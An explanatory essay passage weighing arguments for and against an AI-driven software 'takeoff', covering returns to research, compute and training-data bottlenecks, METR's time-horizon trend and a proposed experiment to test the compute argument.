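A takeoff doesn't require the equations to hold forever. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast after A doubles eight or nine times. A physical limit well beyond that point comes too late to prevent a takeoff, and so does a minimum loop time of a few weeks.

AI research also seems easier to automate than most work. It is done on computers, many of its results can be checked automatically, and AI companies have detailed records of how their staff do it. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that take people several months. Some tasks would still be difficult for AI, but their share of the work would keep shrinking.

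Even a takeoff that never accelerated would be important. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times as fast and the pace then stays constant, which would produce a decade of progress every year. This doesn't require a particular value of r, recombination, or a growing stock of usable designs.

The best argument against a takeoff is that nobody has observed software progress without growing compute. Every estimate of r comes from a period in which companies used more chips each year, and some of the most valuable designs work well only at large scale. If most software gains depend on larger and larger experiments, millions of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of useful things to test. The true r for software alone would then be lower than the published values, several of which are already close to 1.

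The equations may also fail during a takeoff. Economists developed them for fields that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas in a takeoff software would improve many times over in a year. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra researchers can't speed it up. Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, but it is unclear how far this extends to subjects such as biology, which may depend on slow experiments.

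The company data do not settle the question, because a one-time doubling of the pace is compatible with both views. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that designs its own successor is not here yet and is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A more informative test would be for a company to give some of its teams many more AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments. If their progress kept accelerating, the argument from compute would be much weaker, and if its pace rose once and then levelled off, the argument would be much stronger.
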